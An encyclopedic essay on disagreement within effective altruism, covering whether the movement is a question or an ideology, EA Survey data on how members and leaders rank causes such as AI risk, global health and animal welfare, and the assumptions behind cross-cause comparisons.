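# Disagreement in effective altruism over causes, methods and whether some AI safety work does harm

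## What does it mean to call effective altruism a question?

Effective altruism is a social movement, with a small research field attached, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time and then do it. It formed in the late 2000s, when several groups with overlapping interests began to come together. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to assess charities with techniques they had used at a hedge fund. In Oxford in 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the trainee doctor Bernadette Young started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. A third group, worried about human extinction and especially artificial intelligence, gathered at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at the Singularity Institute in California and on the discussion site LessWrong.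 Much of the moral argument came from Peter Singer, who had argued in a 1972 essay that the distance between a donor and a stranger in need makes no moral difference. The name dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can and a careers charity, 80,000 Hours, needed a joint parent body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) lists four areas on which effective altruists have converged: global health and development, animal welfare (mostly in factory farms), global catastrophes such as pandemics and AI disasters, and building the movement itself. Members rank these very differently. Some who put catastrophes first are longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority.

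Charity evaluators such as GiveWell tell donors where to give. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's main website, insecticide-treated bed nets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, and donors have used GiveWell's research to give more than $2 billion, saving an estimated 340,000 lives. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is far larger than most funders. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set it up, and it had directed over $4 billion in grants by June 2025. 80,000 Hours, named after the hours in a typical working life, gives career advice and now steers people mainly towards work on problems that AI could cause. On the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, members post arguments and vote them up or down.

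### The vocabulary, and the test for choosing a cause

A cause area is a broad problem to work on, such as malaria or AI risk. An intervention is one specific way of working on it, such as handing out bed nets or lobbying for a law. Two people can fully agree on the cause and still disagree almost completely about the intervention.

To compare options with uncertain results, members use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this measure it beats a grant that saves 60 for certain. Members also ask about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway. A donor who pays for a clinic that the government was about to build has changed little, apart from freeing the government's money. Work is net-negative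 when the world would have been better off without it. Calling work net-negative is a much stronger criticism than saying the money would have done more good elsewhere, since a project can do a great deal of good and still fall short of the best alternative.

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do. Alignment is the task of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. AI safety is the wider field, including policy and advocacy, that aims to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. *Effective altruism in depth* compares a few thousand alignment researchers with hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, who make AI more powerful. The comparison assumes that alignment work can be distinguished from work that makes AI more powerful, which some effective altruists doubt.

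Choosing between cause areas, or cause prioritisation, usually starts from scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale (or importance) is how much good would come from solving the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets already. People often treat these as a checklist. *Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, treats them as an equation instead, in the form that 80,000 Hours uses:

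good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the middle units cancel. In an invented example, solving 1% of a problem is worth 10,000 units of good, and a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of it. If the world spends $10 million a year on the problem, an extra $100,000 is a 1% increase and does 1,000 units of good. If the world already spends $1 billion, the same $100,000 is a 0.01% increase and does only 10. The donation does a hundred times more good when the problem is more neglected. But this calculation holds tractability fixed, assuming that a given percentage increase in resources solves the same share of the problem whatever the starting budget. That assumption fails for a political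 campaign that achieves nothing until it passes some threshold.

According to the essay, very few people try to solve the equation with real numbers. More often they make a rough comparison. *Effective altruism in depth* notes that the United States spends about $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and about $280 billion a year on counterterrorism, although terrorism has killed about 500,000 people in fifty years and COVID-19 killed over 21 million. This comparison covers scale and neglectedness, but it doesn't show whether another dollar for pandemic prevention would achieve anything, which needs a separate argument.

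### Toner's argument

The most cited account of what unites effective altruists is *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, a post by Helen Toner that was online by December 2014. Toner, who later became a researcher on AI policy and a member of OpenAI's board, argued that it makes no sense to ask what someone has to believe to be an effective altruist. On her account, effective altruists share only a question: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" Feminists, by contrast, share an answer to whether men and women should be equal, and libertarians share an answer about how large a role government should play in private life.

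If effective altruism is a question, the movement's causes are "best guesses, not core ideas". Her model was GiveWell, which revises its recommendations as information comes in and has never claimed that deworming or cash transfers are part of its mission. She also argued that a newcomer with a different favourite cause might be right, since nobody in the movement knew how to think about political change or could measure the long-term effects of schooling poor children. She thought members should tell such a person that they want to be persuaded, and mean it. She advised against the label "effective altruist" because it sounds like a boast about one's results.

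A reader objected that the question comes with a method, which is to treat everyone as about equally important, compare all options with an open mind, stay humble about conclusions, and use evidence and reason. Toner agreed and wrote that she would include these points if she rewrote the post. She added that she had wanted to change the term's connotations and how members thought about it, and had never meant to give a formal definition.

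MacAskill made a bolder, academic version of the claim in *Effective Altruism*, calling effective altruism "a project, rather than a set of normative commitments". Yet he also described the project as maximising, impartial, aligned with science and tentatively welfarist (taking goodness to consist in how well individuals' lives go). Many people would not accept all of these principles.

### Fodor's objection, and the answers to it

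In *Effective altruism is an ideology, not (just) a question*, Fodor (2019) defined an ideology as a set of beliefs and perspectives that shapes how people see the world. He gave it three features: its adherents favour some questions over others, favour certain theoretical frameworks for answering them, and as a result favour some answers and neglect the rest.

Fodor argued that asking how to do the most good already presupposes that one can compare the value of different causes, and that good consequences matter more than, say, a historical tie between the helper and the people helped. A virtue ethicist might instead ask what a virtuous person would do about poverty, and a Marxist might ask which social systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them. Fodor also found that members of the movement relied almost exclusively on experiments, mathematical models and abstract philosophy,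 and largely ignored sociology, ethnography and historical case studies.

Fodor's most interesting argument was that members had never compared their favoured answers with other causes that could be defended in the same way. He reduced the case for AI safety to a few steps: many experts think superhuman AI is possible within decades, some give plausible reasons to expect disaster, very few people work on preventing it, and so the expected impact of doing so is very high. He then applied similar reasoning to other subjects. Many scholars of politics and society think global capitalism causes enormous suffering, and hardly anyone works out practical alternatives. A sizeable minority of philosophers believe in God, many religions teach that eternal suffering awaits those with the wrong beliefs, and little money goes into finding out which religion, if any, is true. His other example was resource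 depletion, and a search of the EA Forum for that term found nothing. Fodor did not claim that these were good causes.

Readers on the forum disputed some of Fodor's facts. Open Philanthropy had commissioned or published more than ten historical case studies on philanthropy, and GiveWell's support for deworming relied on regression analysis, another method Fodor had called neglected. One critic had already written at length on capitalism and socialism. Others objected that his parallel left out tractability, without which the usual test is inconclusive. On neglectedness, one reader guessed that the world spends over $10 billion a year on each of the three alternatives, compared with tens of millions on AI safety at the time. Fodor had partly anticipated this objection by arguing that AI as a whole also attracts billions, and that what matters is the money going to the specific neglected part.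 The omission of tractability weakens his parallel more than his historical claim, since a good reason given in a 2019 comment thread need not be the reason the movement chose its causes.

Another critic objected that Fodor's three marks of an ideology would also make climate science one, since climate scientists favour certain questions and methods and dismiss certain answers. This critic thought a group becomes ideological when its members mix values with factual claims and then take the factual claims for granted. This seems the better use of the word, and it also shows that the label matters little. Fodor was glad that effective altruism was an ideology, because he thought a mere question would have little to add to the world. He wanted members to state their assumptions and defend them.

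The reply that conceded most was that Toner's slogan had always been an aspiration. Several readers granted that "ideology" described the community well enough but wanted to keep the slogan as something to live up to, and one said that dropping it would feel like giving up. This fits Toner's own account of what she was doing, but it also means that the slogan is not evidence of how members behave. *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good*, a forum post of December 2022, gives one person's impression after a year in close contact with the movement, which was that it was largely a community built around an ideology, many of whose members wished it were a question. Fodor had not changed his mind, and made the same case in *Is EA an Ideology?*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Critiques of EA.

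### What a member has to accept

If effective altruism is more than the bare question but isn't defined by its current list of causes, it must include some set of commitments. Berkey proposes four in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*: that people's needs and interests give others strong reasons to help them, that those needs count equally wherever the people live, that decisions about helping should rest on the best available evidence, and that well-off people have at least some obligation to help, whether or not they feel inclined to.

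These conditions exclude many people. A donor who thinks she has just as much reason to give everything to her fellow citizens, when foreigners would clearly gain far more, fails the second. A multimillionaire who gives away a tenth of one percent of his income fails the fourth, however well he chooses the charity. But the conditions leave most of the live disputes open. A member may believe in rights that nobody should violate even for a better outcome, may give extra weight to the worst off, and may be a libertarian or a socialist. On existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, Berkey finds the four commitments compatible both with making its reduction the top priority and with seeing no reason to put money there rather than into fighting poverty. The answer depends on whether bringing happy people into existence is good in itself, which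 the commitments do not settle. They allow less latitude on animals, whose suffering a member may discount only modestly against a similar amount of human suffering.

Chappell requires less, only a "cause agnostic" commitment to following the evidence in order to help others most effectively. He claims only that taking part is better than not taking part. Berkey replies to views of this kind that members do criticise rich people who spend everything on luxuries or give to the local opera house, and that they would have no grounds to do so if there were no obligation to help. He notes that his position is inconsistent with MacAskill's definition too. These philosophers all sympathise with the movement, but they disagree about how much it commits its members to beyond asking a question.

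Both Berkey and Chappell deny that effective altruism is just utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Logically, they are surely right. But Berkey also cites a 2015 survey in which 56% of effective altruists called themselves utilitarians, another 13% held some other theory that judges acts by their consequences, and only 8% chose one of the main rival theories. Principles that are open to almost anyone can still attract mostly one sort of person, and the people they attract decide which causes are considered.

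Some critics say the movement cannot take radical political change seriously. Chappell replies that if the evidence makes such change a better bet than the alternatives, the principles recommend it, and if it does not, the critic has no reason to prefer it. This works as a defence of the principles, but it does not answer Fodor's complaint that nobody had looked into such change. Chappell openly sets such sociological matters aside as of limited philosophical interest.

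### What the description predicts

If Toner's description is a claim about how members behave, it implies that people should change causes when the arguments change, which can be checked. A shift in the movement's overall priorities would be weak evidence of this, because those priorities also shift when newcomers arrive with different interests and old members leave. Individuals who changed causes and can explain why are better evidence. A lack of change would not refute the description if the evidence about the causes had stayed much the same.

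If effective altruism is a question, criticism should change decisions. Members clearly welcome criticism. Chappell mentions a contest that paid $120,000 in prizes for the best criticisms of the movement, and Fodor's post reached 164 points on the forum, which annoyed one critic, who thought readers were too generous to anyone who attacked them. But prizes and votes are easy to give, and it would be stronger evidence if a funder withdrew a grant or an evaluator reversed a recommendation because of an argument.

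If effective altruism is a question, no particular answer should be a condition of membership. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the movement's principles as taking part, whichever issue they choose. One forum reader nevertheless reported "quite some social disapproval" when arguing that AI safety was not an effective cause. The movement cannot formally exclude anyone, so the test of its openness is whether a person who accepts something like Berkey's four commitments but rejects the popular causes can still get a job, a grant or a serious reply. A single organisation may reasonably settle on an answer, as a malaria charity does when it hires people who care about malaria. But if most of the movement's employers and its main funder settled on the same answer, dissenters would remain members in name but have very little to do.

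## How far do effective altruists disagree about causes?

Effective altruists favour different causes, and the most involved members rank them differently from less involved ones. The evidence comes mainly from the EA Survey, which began in 2014. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. The latest edition opened in December 2024, and Rethink Priorities published the answers about causes a year later. About 1,850 people rated how much priority the movement should give to each cause.

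Respondents rated causes on a five-point scale, which Elsey and Moss (2024) set out in full in *EA Survey*, their report on the previous edition. They could rate a cause as deserving no resources, not a priority but deserving some resources, deserving significant resources, a near-top priority, or the top priority. In the 2024 edition, 35% of respondents rated AI risk the top priority and 30% gave that rating to global health and poverty. About 70% rated each of these causes a top or near-top priority.

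Respondents were more divided over animal welfare than over biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that 62% put biosecurity at or near the top, but only 15% made it the top priority. Animal welfare had more top ratings (21%) but also more low ones, so its average was slightly lower. Mental health came last, with 5% calling it the top priority. The top-priority shares for these five causes add up to 106%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one.

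Climate change had a lower average rating than most causes, but opinion was split, with about 35% of respondents putting it at or near the top and 38% saying it should get few resources or none. At least half of respondents thought that every cause on the list deserved significant resources. Most of the disagreement is about how to rank causes and divide resources among them, and few members want the movement to drop a cause entirely.

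### How members would divide the money

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents what share of the movement's resources should go to each of four categories. Ballan reports that, on average, they gave 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to everything else. The averages add up to more than 100% because each includes only the people who filled in that category. Scaled down to total 100%, they are roughly 35%, 33%, 23% and 9%.

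The averages could look this balanced even if members disagreed completely. If half the respondents gave 70% to longtermist causes and nothing to near-term human ones, and the other half did the reverse, both categories would average 35%, although nobody would hold the average view. The real answers were not that extreme, but they varied widely. In each category, a few respondents allocated everything and some allocated nothing.

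The 2022 survey, with about 3,000 respondents, gives a better idea of how far the camps overlap. Elsey and Moss looked at which causes each person rated highest. They counted AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and other existential risks as longtermist, and global poverty and mental health as "neartermist". They found that 38% of respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, 21% only to a neartermist one and 26% to both. Another 16% gave it to neither, because they preferred something like animal welfare or climate change.

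They also compared causes in pairs. For causes A and B, a response counts as 1 if it rates A higher, 0.5 if it rates them equally, and 0 if it rates B higher. The average estimates how often respondents would choose A if they had to pick one. Respondents clearly preferred biosecurity to climate change (about 0.67) and global poverty to mental health (about 0.75). Scores between AI, global poverty and biosecurity were close to 0.5, which could mean either that everyone rates the two causes equally or that half the respondents strongly prefer each. The counts of highest ratings suggest that both happen.

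### The split over longtermism

Members divide more sharply over longtermism itself. In 2022, Rethink Priorities asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. Elsey and Moss report that 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. The answers had two peaks, with "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" each more common than a neutral answer. Both peaks remained in 2024, when average agreement was about a tenth of a point lower on the five-point scale.

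The apparent size of the longtermist camp depends heavily on the survey question. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism. The 2022 survey used a new statement, so its lower figure doesn't show that a fifth of the movement abandoned the view within two years. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, global poverty received more top-priority ratings than any other single cause. But when respondents had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than chose any other area. People who prioritized several different causes chose it, including 46% of those who had rated climate change a top priority.

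The survey's category labels also make the results hard to interpret. One reader of the 2024 results asked why AI risk should count as longtermist, when many members expect dangerous AI within ten years and fear for people already alive. Moss answered that respondents who rated AI risk highly allocated almost twice as much to the longtermist category. But the category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so a person worried only about the present generation would also have put AI there. The 35% allocation therefore doesn't measure how many members care mainly about the distant future.

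### Which beliefs go with which causes

Four of the other ideas Rethink Priorities asked about tend to go together. People who accept longtermism are more likely to be comfortable with interventions with a small chance of a very large effect, to accept risk-neutrality (judging options by expected value even if they may well achieve nothing), and to think that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds. In 2022, 66% of respondents were comfortable with such interventions, but only 37% accepted risk-neutrality and 27% accepted the claim about digital minds.

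In both the 2022 and 2024 surveys, people who held these four ideas gave higher priority to AI risk and lower priority to global health and climate change. Support for biosecurity and nuclear security was only weakly related to any of the four, although both causes are usually classed as longtermist. Respondents who rated AI risk highly were also less willing to have the movement defer to mainstream experts. Those who thought ants may well be capable of experiences such as pain tended to be more supportive of animal welfare.

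These associations are moderate. In the comments on the 2022 results, Moss put the correlation between accepting longtermism and favouring longtermist over neartermist causes at 0.457. Squaring that gives about 0.21, so the belief accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in that preference. Comfort with low-probability, high-impact interventions predicted people's preferences about equally well. Many members who accept longtermism still favour causes that the belief would not predict.

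Background and habits explain even less. In the 2019 data, vegetarians and vegans were 32 percentage points more likely than others to choose animal welfare as their one broad area, and members of LessWrong were about 20 points more likely to choose the long-term future. Yet Rethink Priorities' statistical models, which included many such characteristics, explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in people's answers. In 2022, men, white respondents and younger people leaned somewhat more towards longtermist causes. One reader speculated that distance from suffering makes longtermism easier to accept. In 2024, women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did, but these differences were small compared with those linked to engagement.

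### More engaged and less engaged members

Rethink Priorities counts respondents as highly engaged if they rate their own engagement with the movement's ideas and community at one of the top two points on a five-point scale. In the 2024 survey, the highly engaged gave an average of 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes. Everyone else gave an average of 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term human causes. The highly engaged also rated animal welfare higher and climate change lower.

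This affects every figure above, because people choose whether to take the survey, and highly engaged members are more likely to do so. The published averages imply that about 57% of the 2024 respondents were highly engaged. If the true share in the wider movement were only a fifth, a figure made up for illustration, the average allocation would be about 43% to near-term human causes and 32% to longtermist ones. Nobody knows the true share, but the overall results probably overstate support for longtermist causes among people who think of themselves as effective altruists.

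One reader of Elsey and Moss objected that "engagement" mostly means working directly on one of the movement's causes, so someone who earns a salary elsewhere and donates much of it to global health counts as less engaged, however committed they are. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but replied that the pattern also appears with other measures, including whether a respondent has taken the Giving What We Can pledge. That is a good answer to the objection, but it leaves open whether involvement persuades people of longtermism or people who dislike longtermism never become involved.

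### What has changed since 2015

Global health and poverty was clearly the leading cause in 2015. Ratings of most causes then rose until about 2020 and have diverged since. In 2024, climate change and mental health had their lowest average ratings on record, and biosecurity was rated lower than in 2022. Only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily. AI risk is now level with global health, and animal welfare is among the leading causes for the first time.

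Some of this shift could come from a change in who answered the survey. Moss noted that highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, which by itself would raise the average rating for AI. But ratings of AI risk rose among both more and less engaged respondents over those years, so the mix of respondents does not explain the whole increase.

Toner's description implies that individuals should change their answers. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from 2019, when Rethink Priorities asked people whether they prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured on joining. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% did. Among those who named their old cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 11% from climate change. Just over half of those who switched now favoured the long-term future. Highly engaged people were more likely to have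 switched.

A figure of 42% is high for a movement whose critics call it an ideology, and it is some evidence for Toner's view. But the switching was lopsided. Among people who chose global poverty as their one broad area, 84% had never changed cause, whereas 55% of those who chose the long-term future had come to it from something else. This could mean that the arguments for longtermism are good, or that newcomers adopt the views of the people around them, but the published results don't show what persuaded people to move. Global poverty was also where most people started, so it had the most people who could leave.

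The survey also misses people who have left. If 60 members favour global health and 40 favour AI safety, and 20 of the global health supporters leave, the next survey will show an even split although nobody has changed their mind. One forum member said they knew many people who had lost interest because the movement turned to longtermism, and Moss thought it quite possible that departures explain part of the link between engagement and longtermism. Even among people who still answered the 2019 survey, a difference over causes was the second most common reason for losing interest during the previous year.

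Some people's decision to join effective altruism depended on its support for their favoured cause. Elsey and Moss report that, in a supplementary survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24, most said the movement's ideas had attracted them more than its particular causes. 57% thought it at least probable that they would have joined even if the movement had neglected the cause they then cared about most, but almost a third thought they probably would not have.

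The 2024 EA Survey appears to be the latest. The forum's list of survey posts, *Effective Altruism Survey*, has nothing after it, and a reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been none in 2025. The movement's circumstances have changed since that survey. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the movement is growing again while the Trump administration and some powerful figures in Silicon Valley attack it over its warnings about AI. One member told AFP that effective altruism is not monolithic. The 2024 figures support him, but they don't cover people who have joined since.

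### Members compared with leaders

The Centre for Effective Altruism holds a yearly gathering, now called the Meta Coordination Forum, for people who influence the movement's direction. "Meta" work is work on the movement itself, such as recruiting people or deciding which causes to promote. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people who attended in 2024. Their average allocations continue the pattern among members, with one exception:

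| Group, 2024 | Longtermist | Near-term, humans | Near-term, animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less engaged members | 29.7% | 45.8% | about 22% (calculated) |
| All members surveyed | 35.0% | 36.6% | 24.3% |
| Highly engaged members | 38.9% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| People at the forum | 45.2% | 22.6% | 23.8% |

Leaders and members want almost the same share of spending to go to animals. They disagree about how much should go to people alive today and how much to longtermist causes, and the leaders' preferences are closest to those of the most engaged members. Global health receives a larger share of actual spending than either group would give it.

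The leaders also disagreed with each other, allocating anywhere from about 25% to about 80% to longtermist causes. When Rethink Priorities asked about narrower causes, the average allocation to AI safety was 26.8%, but individual answers ranged from about 5% to 45%. Answers for global health ranged from about 5% to 40%.

At the 2023 forum, the 38 people who answered the question about causes wanted 47% of resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI, 14% towards helping humans in the near term and 12% towards helping animals. In the 2024 results, AI's share had fallen by almost half and the share for animals had doubled, but leaders' views probably changed less than that. The organisers had changed the categories, and they chose the 2024 guests with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding. With groups this small, a different guest list can easily change the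 result.

People have complained about the guest list for years. After the 2019 event, then called the Leaders Forum, one critic pointed out that the organisations represented were mostly concerned with longtermism or existential risk, and that global poverty groups were largely missing. The Centre's director accepted that the selection was probably biased, since three of its staff had voted on whom to invite. He thought it fairer to describe the guests as people the staff wanted to bring together than as the movement's leaders. A reader of Elsey and Moss argued that people cite the leaders' low interest in global health as a reason to give it less priority, even though its supporters had historically not been invited.

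The answers are also not fully independent of each other or carefully considered. In the 2023 survey, 23 guests rated how far their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, on its priorities. The average rating was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (total). In 2024 the guests had half an hour for the whole survey, and two of them later wrote that they had felt rushed.

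Before the 2023 event, the organisers also invited ordinary members to give their views, and 36 did. Michel, one of the organisers, warned that these respondents were probably not representative. Several wanted AI safety and effective altruism to remain distinct, and some felt that discussion of AI had come to dominate the movement and had made things harder for people working on other problems.

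The organisers asked the 2023 guests how likely it was that a cause now getting little attention deserves more than a fifth of the movement's resources. The 31 who answered put the probability at 26% on average, with a median of 10%. The causes they suggested included war and the welfare of digital minds, wild animals and invertebrates. Many of them criticised the question, partly because it did not say how broad a cause had to be.

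## Why do they rank causes differently?

Two effective altruists can accept the same principles and do the same arithmetic but rank causes in opposite orders because they start from different assumptions. These assumptions are uncertain or depend on a person's values: how much a hen's suffering matters, whether people who do not exist yet count, how to weigh very small chances of very large effects, how far to trust an estimate that no trial supports, and how likely an AI catastrophe is. In the EA Survey, beliefs on several of these points correlate with the causes people favor.

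### Three grants of $1 million

Suppose a donor can give $1 million to malaria prevention, to AI safety or to campaigns for laying hens. Published figures exist for malaria, but those for AI and hens are round numbers chosen for illustration.

The first grant averts 200 deaths if malaria prevention averts one for every $5,000, which Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* cites as GiveWell's average. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, estimates the cost per death averted at $3,000 to $5,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. GiveWell (2026) has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention and expects it to save more than 235,000 lives, or one for roughly every $4,300. Across these estimates, which range from $3,000 to the movement's own figure of $5,500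 for bed nets, the grant averts between about 180 and 330 deaths.

If the AI grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, given the 8 billion people alive. If it lowers the chance by one in a hundred million, it saves 80. At one in 40 million, it saves 200, the same number as the malaria grant.

The third grant pays for campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It improves 10 million hen-years, where a hen-year is one year of one hen's life. If each averted malaria death adds 50 years of life, the malaria grant adds 10,000 human life-years. The hen grant does as much good if improving one hen-year is worth 0.001 of a human life-year, or about nine hours of human life.

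The table puts the grants in the same unit, counting 50 years for every human life.

| Grant | Assumption | Human life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | $5,000 per death averted | 10,000 |
| Hens | An improved hen-year is worth 0.01 of a human life-year | 100,000 |
| Hens | It is worth 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| AI | Cuts extinction risk by one in a million; only present people count | 400,000 |
| AI | Cuts it by one in a hundred million; only present people count | 4,000 |
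| AI | Cuts it by one in a hundred million; a trillion future people also count | about 500,000 |

Any of the three grants can rank first, depending on the inputs. The published malaria figures rarely determine the order, because they differ by less than a factor of two, while the other inputs differ by factors of a hundred or more.

Rethink Priorities has tried to put such comparisons into a single cross-cause model, which it launched in May 2026 together with a fund that divides donations according to the results. Its *Methodology* sets out four steps. Researchers first simulate what each of several grantmaking funds achieves, thousands or millions of times, in the fund's own units, such as years of chicken suffering averted. They then define several worldviews, each a set of answers to questions like those above, and give each one a credence, a number for how much weight it deserves. Next,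 the model uses each worldview to turn the simulations into one score per fund. Finally, it combines the scores to allocate an assumed $200 million, $2 million at a time, and lowers a fund's score as that fund receives money.

### How much a hen's experience counts

Davis estimates that farmers raise and slaughter about ten times as many land animals each year as there are people. Because there are so many, animal welfare can compete with human causes even for someone who gives each animal only a modest moral weight.

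The hen grant's value per hen-year depends on how much the campaign improves a hen's life and how a hen's welfare compares with a person's. Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project estimated welfare ranges to make this comparison. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel, as a fraction of the same difference in humans. A "sentience-adjusted" range multiplies that fraction by the probability that the animal can feel anything, so a range of 0.4 and an 80% probability of sentience give 0.32.

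Vasco Grilo, who commented on Rethink Priorities' launch post, noticed that the welfare ranges in the philosopher Bob Fischer's book roughly equal an animal's number of neurons, as a fraction of a human's, raised to the power 0.188. A hen has about 0.26% as many neurons as a person, so this formula gives it a welfare range of about 0.33. If welfare ranges were proportional to the number of neurons, which Grilo considers a reasonable view, the hen's would be 0.0026.

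The choice between the two figures can decide whether the malaria grant or the hen grant ranks higher. If a healthy year of human life is worth one full human range, the hen grant matches the malaria grant when it improves each hen's life by 0.3% of the hen's range on the first figure, or by 39% on the second. Moving a hen out of a cage could plausibly achieve a 0.3% improvement, but 39% would be an enormous change.

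Rethink Priorities' current model separates the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does, because two options with the same expected value can differ in risk. Helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of suffering as much as a person has the same expected value as helping one that certainly suffers half as much, but a cautious donor may prefer the second because the first might do no good.

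Grilo objected that the short quiz version of the model leaves out a large part of the reasonable range. Its lowest nonzero weight for shrimps was 0.1% of a human's, and he thought a millionth would also be reasonable. Rethink Priorities answered that the quiz is a simplification and that an advanced mode accepts other values. The omission could still matter, since Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its *Frequently asked questions* that small changes in the weights of invertebrates can substantially change the share for animals.

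He also noted that hens kept in different conditions need different amounts of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and so how many ants and termites live in the soil. He estimates that these effects are much larger than the effects on the hens, but does not know whether they are good or bad. Rethink Priorities replied that it knew too little to model such side effects. When Grilo pointed out that it did model effects more than 500 years away, it answered that researchers already have frameworks for extinction risk and at least agree that extinction would be bad. That is a fair distinction, although the model's scope then depends partly on what others have already studied. Another reader, Nick Laing, would have left out both the effects on soil animals and those more than 500 years away.

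### People who do not exist yet

Counting future people raises the weaker version of the AI grant from 4,000 life-years to about 500,000, moving it from below the malaria grant to far above it. The trillion in the example is modest for this debate, since Davis mentions trillions.

Part of the disagreement is moral. On one view, a happy life that never begins is a loss, so the harm of extinction goes beyond the deaths of everyone alive. On another, an act is good only if it is good for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and never being born deprives nobody. Rethink Priorities' current model can represent either view because it weights life-years lived by people born later separately from life-years saved.

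The other part of the disagreement is factual. A trillion people will live only if humanity survives later dangers too. If the risk of extinction stays at 10% per century, humanity can expect to last about ten centuries, and preventing extinction now gains little more than those ten centuries. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 centuries, and preventing extinction now is worth a thousand times as much. The idea that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall is called the time of perils. Rethink Priorities largely adopts it, partly because people who work on extinction commonly hold it, but concedes that the future may turn out differently.

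Even someone who values future people may think their welfare should hardly affect today's decisions. One reason is that an action's effects may fade over time. Another is that a donor may be clueless about those effects, meaning any guess about whether they will be good or bad overall is arbitrary. The current model has a separate discount for each reason in each of six periods, the last starting 500 years from now.

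That last period can easily outweigh everything else. When asked, Rethink Priorities confirmed that putting any weight meaningfully above zero on it gives work on catastrophes a very large score, other things equal. At launch, five of the model's 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, ignored everything more than 100 years away. The far future therefore could not determine the whole allocation. This result reflects the researchers' choice to give weight to worldviews that disregard the far future, and it doesn't show whether those worldviews are right.

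### Tiny probabilities of vast value

A donor who maximises expected value will prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people to saving 200 people for certain. By the same reasoning, a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however small. If a trillion future people are at stake, a grant that cuts extinction risk by one in five billion matches the malaria grant. If a million times as many people are at stake, a cut of one in five quadrillion is enough.

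Critics call this fanaticism. They think it absurd to let 200 children die for a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing. A donor who reasons this way also seems easy to exploit, because any stranger could get her wallet by promising to save enough lives in return, as long as she thinks there is a tiny chance he is telling the truth.

Yet the conclusion is hard to avoid. Most people would give up saving 1,000 people for certain in exchange for a 99% chance of saving 100,000. Suppose they are then offered a series of further swaps, each of which multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of people by 100. After about 1,400 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Someone who prefers saving the original 1,000 to taking the final gamble must either reject one of the swaps, although each looks as good as the first, or deny that a series of improvements adds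 up to an improvement.

One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but small chances add up. If a thousand donors each ignore a chance to cut extinction risk by one in a million, together they give up a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points, or an expected 8 million lives among people alive today. Another reply is to cap how much value any outcome can have. Near the cap, though, a donor would hardly care whether a disaster killed one billion people or two.

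Donors can also be averse to risk, and which cause they favour depends partly on the kind of risk they want to avoid. Rethink Priorities' earlier work distinguished aversion to the worst states of the world, aversion to making no difference or doing harm, and aversion to acting on unknown probabilities. Someone who hates the thought of achieving nothing will favour malaria nets, while someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes may favour work to prevent catastrophes, unless that work has a serious chance of backfiring.

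The current model gives each worldview a risk profile. Rethink Priorities was already trying to guard against fanaticism in 2023, when it built the first version as part of a project testing whether maximising expected value really puts existential risk above everything else. A reader pointed out that the tool ran 150,000 simulations by default, although Rethink Priorities itself said billions were needed before existential risk work came out on top. An outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost never appear in 150,000 runs. In that model, the case for existential risk work depended on events too rare to show up in a default run.

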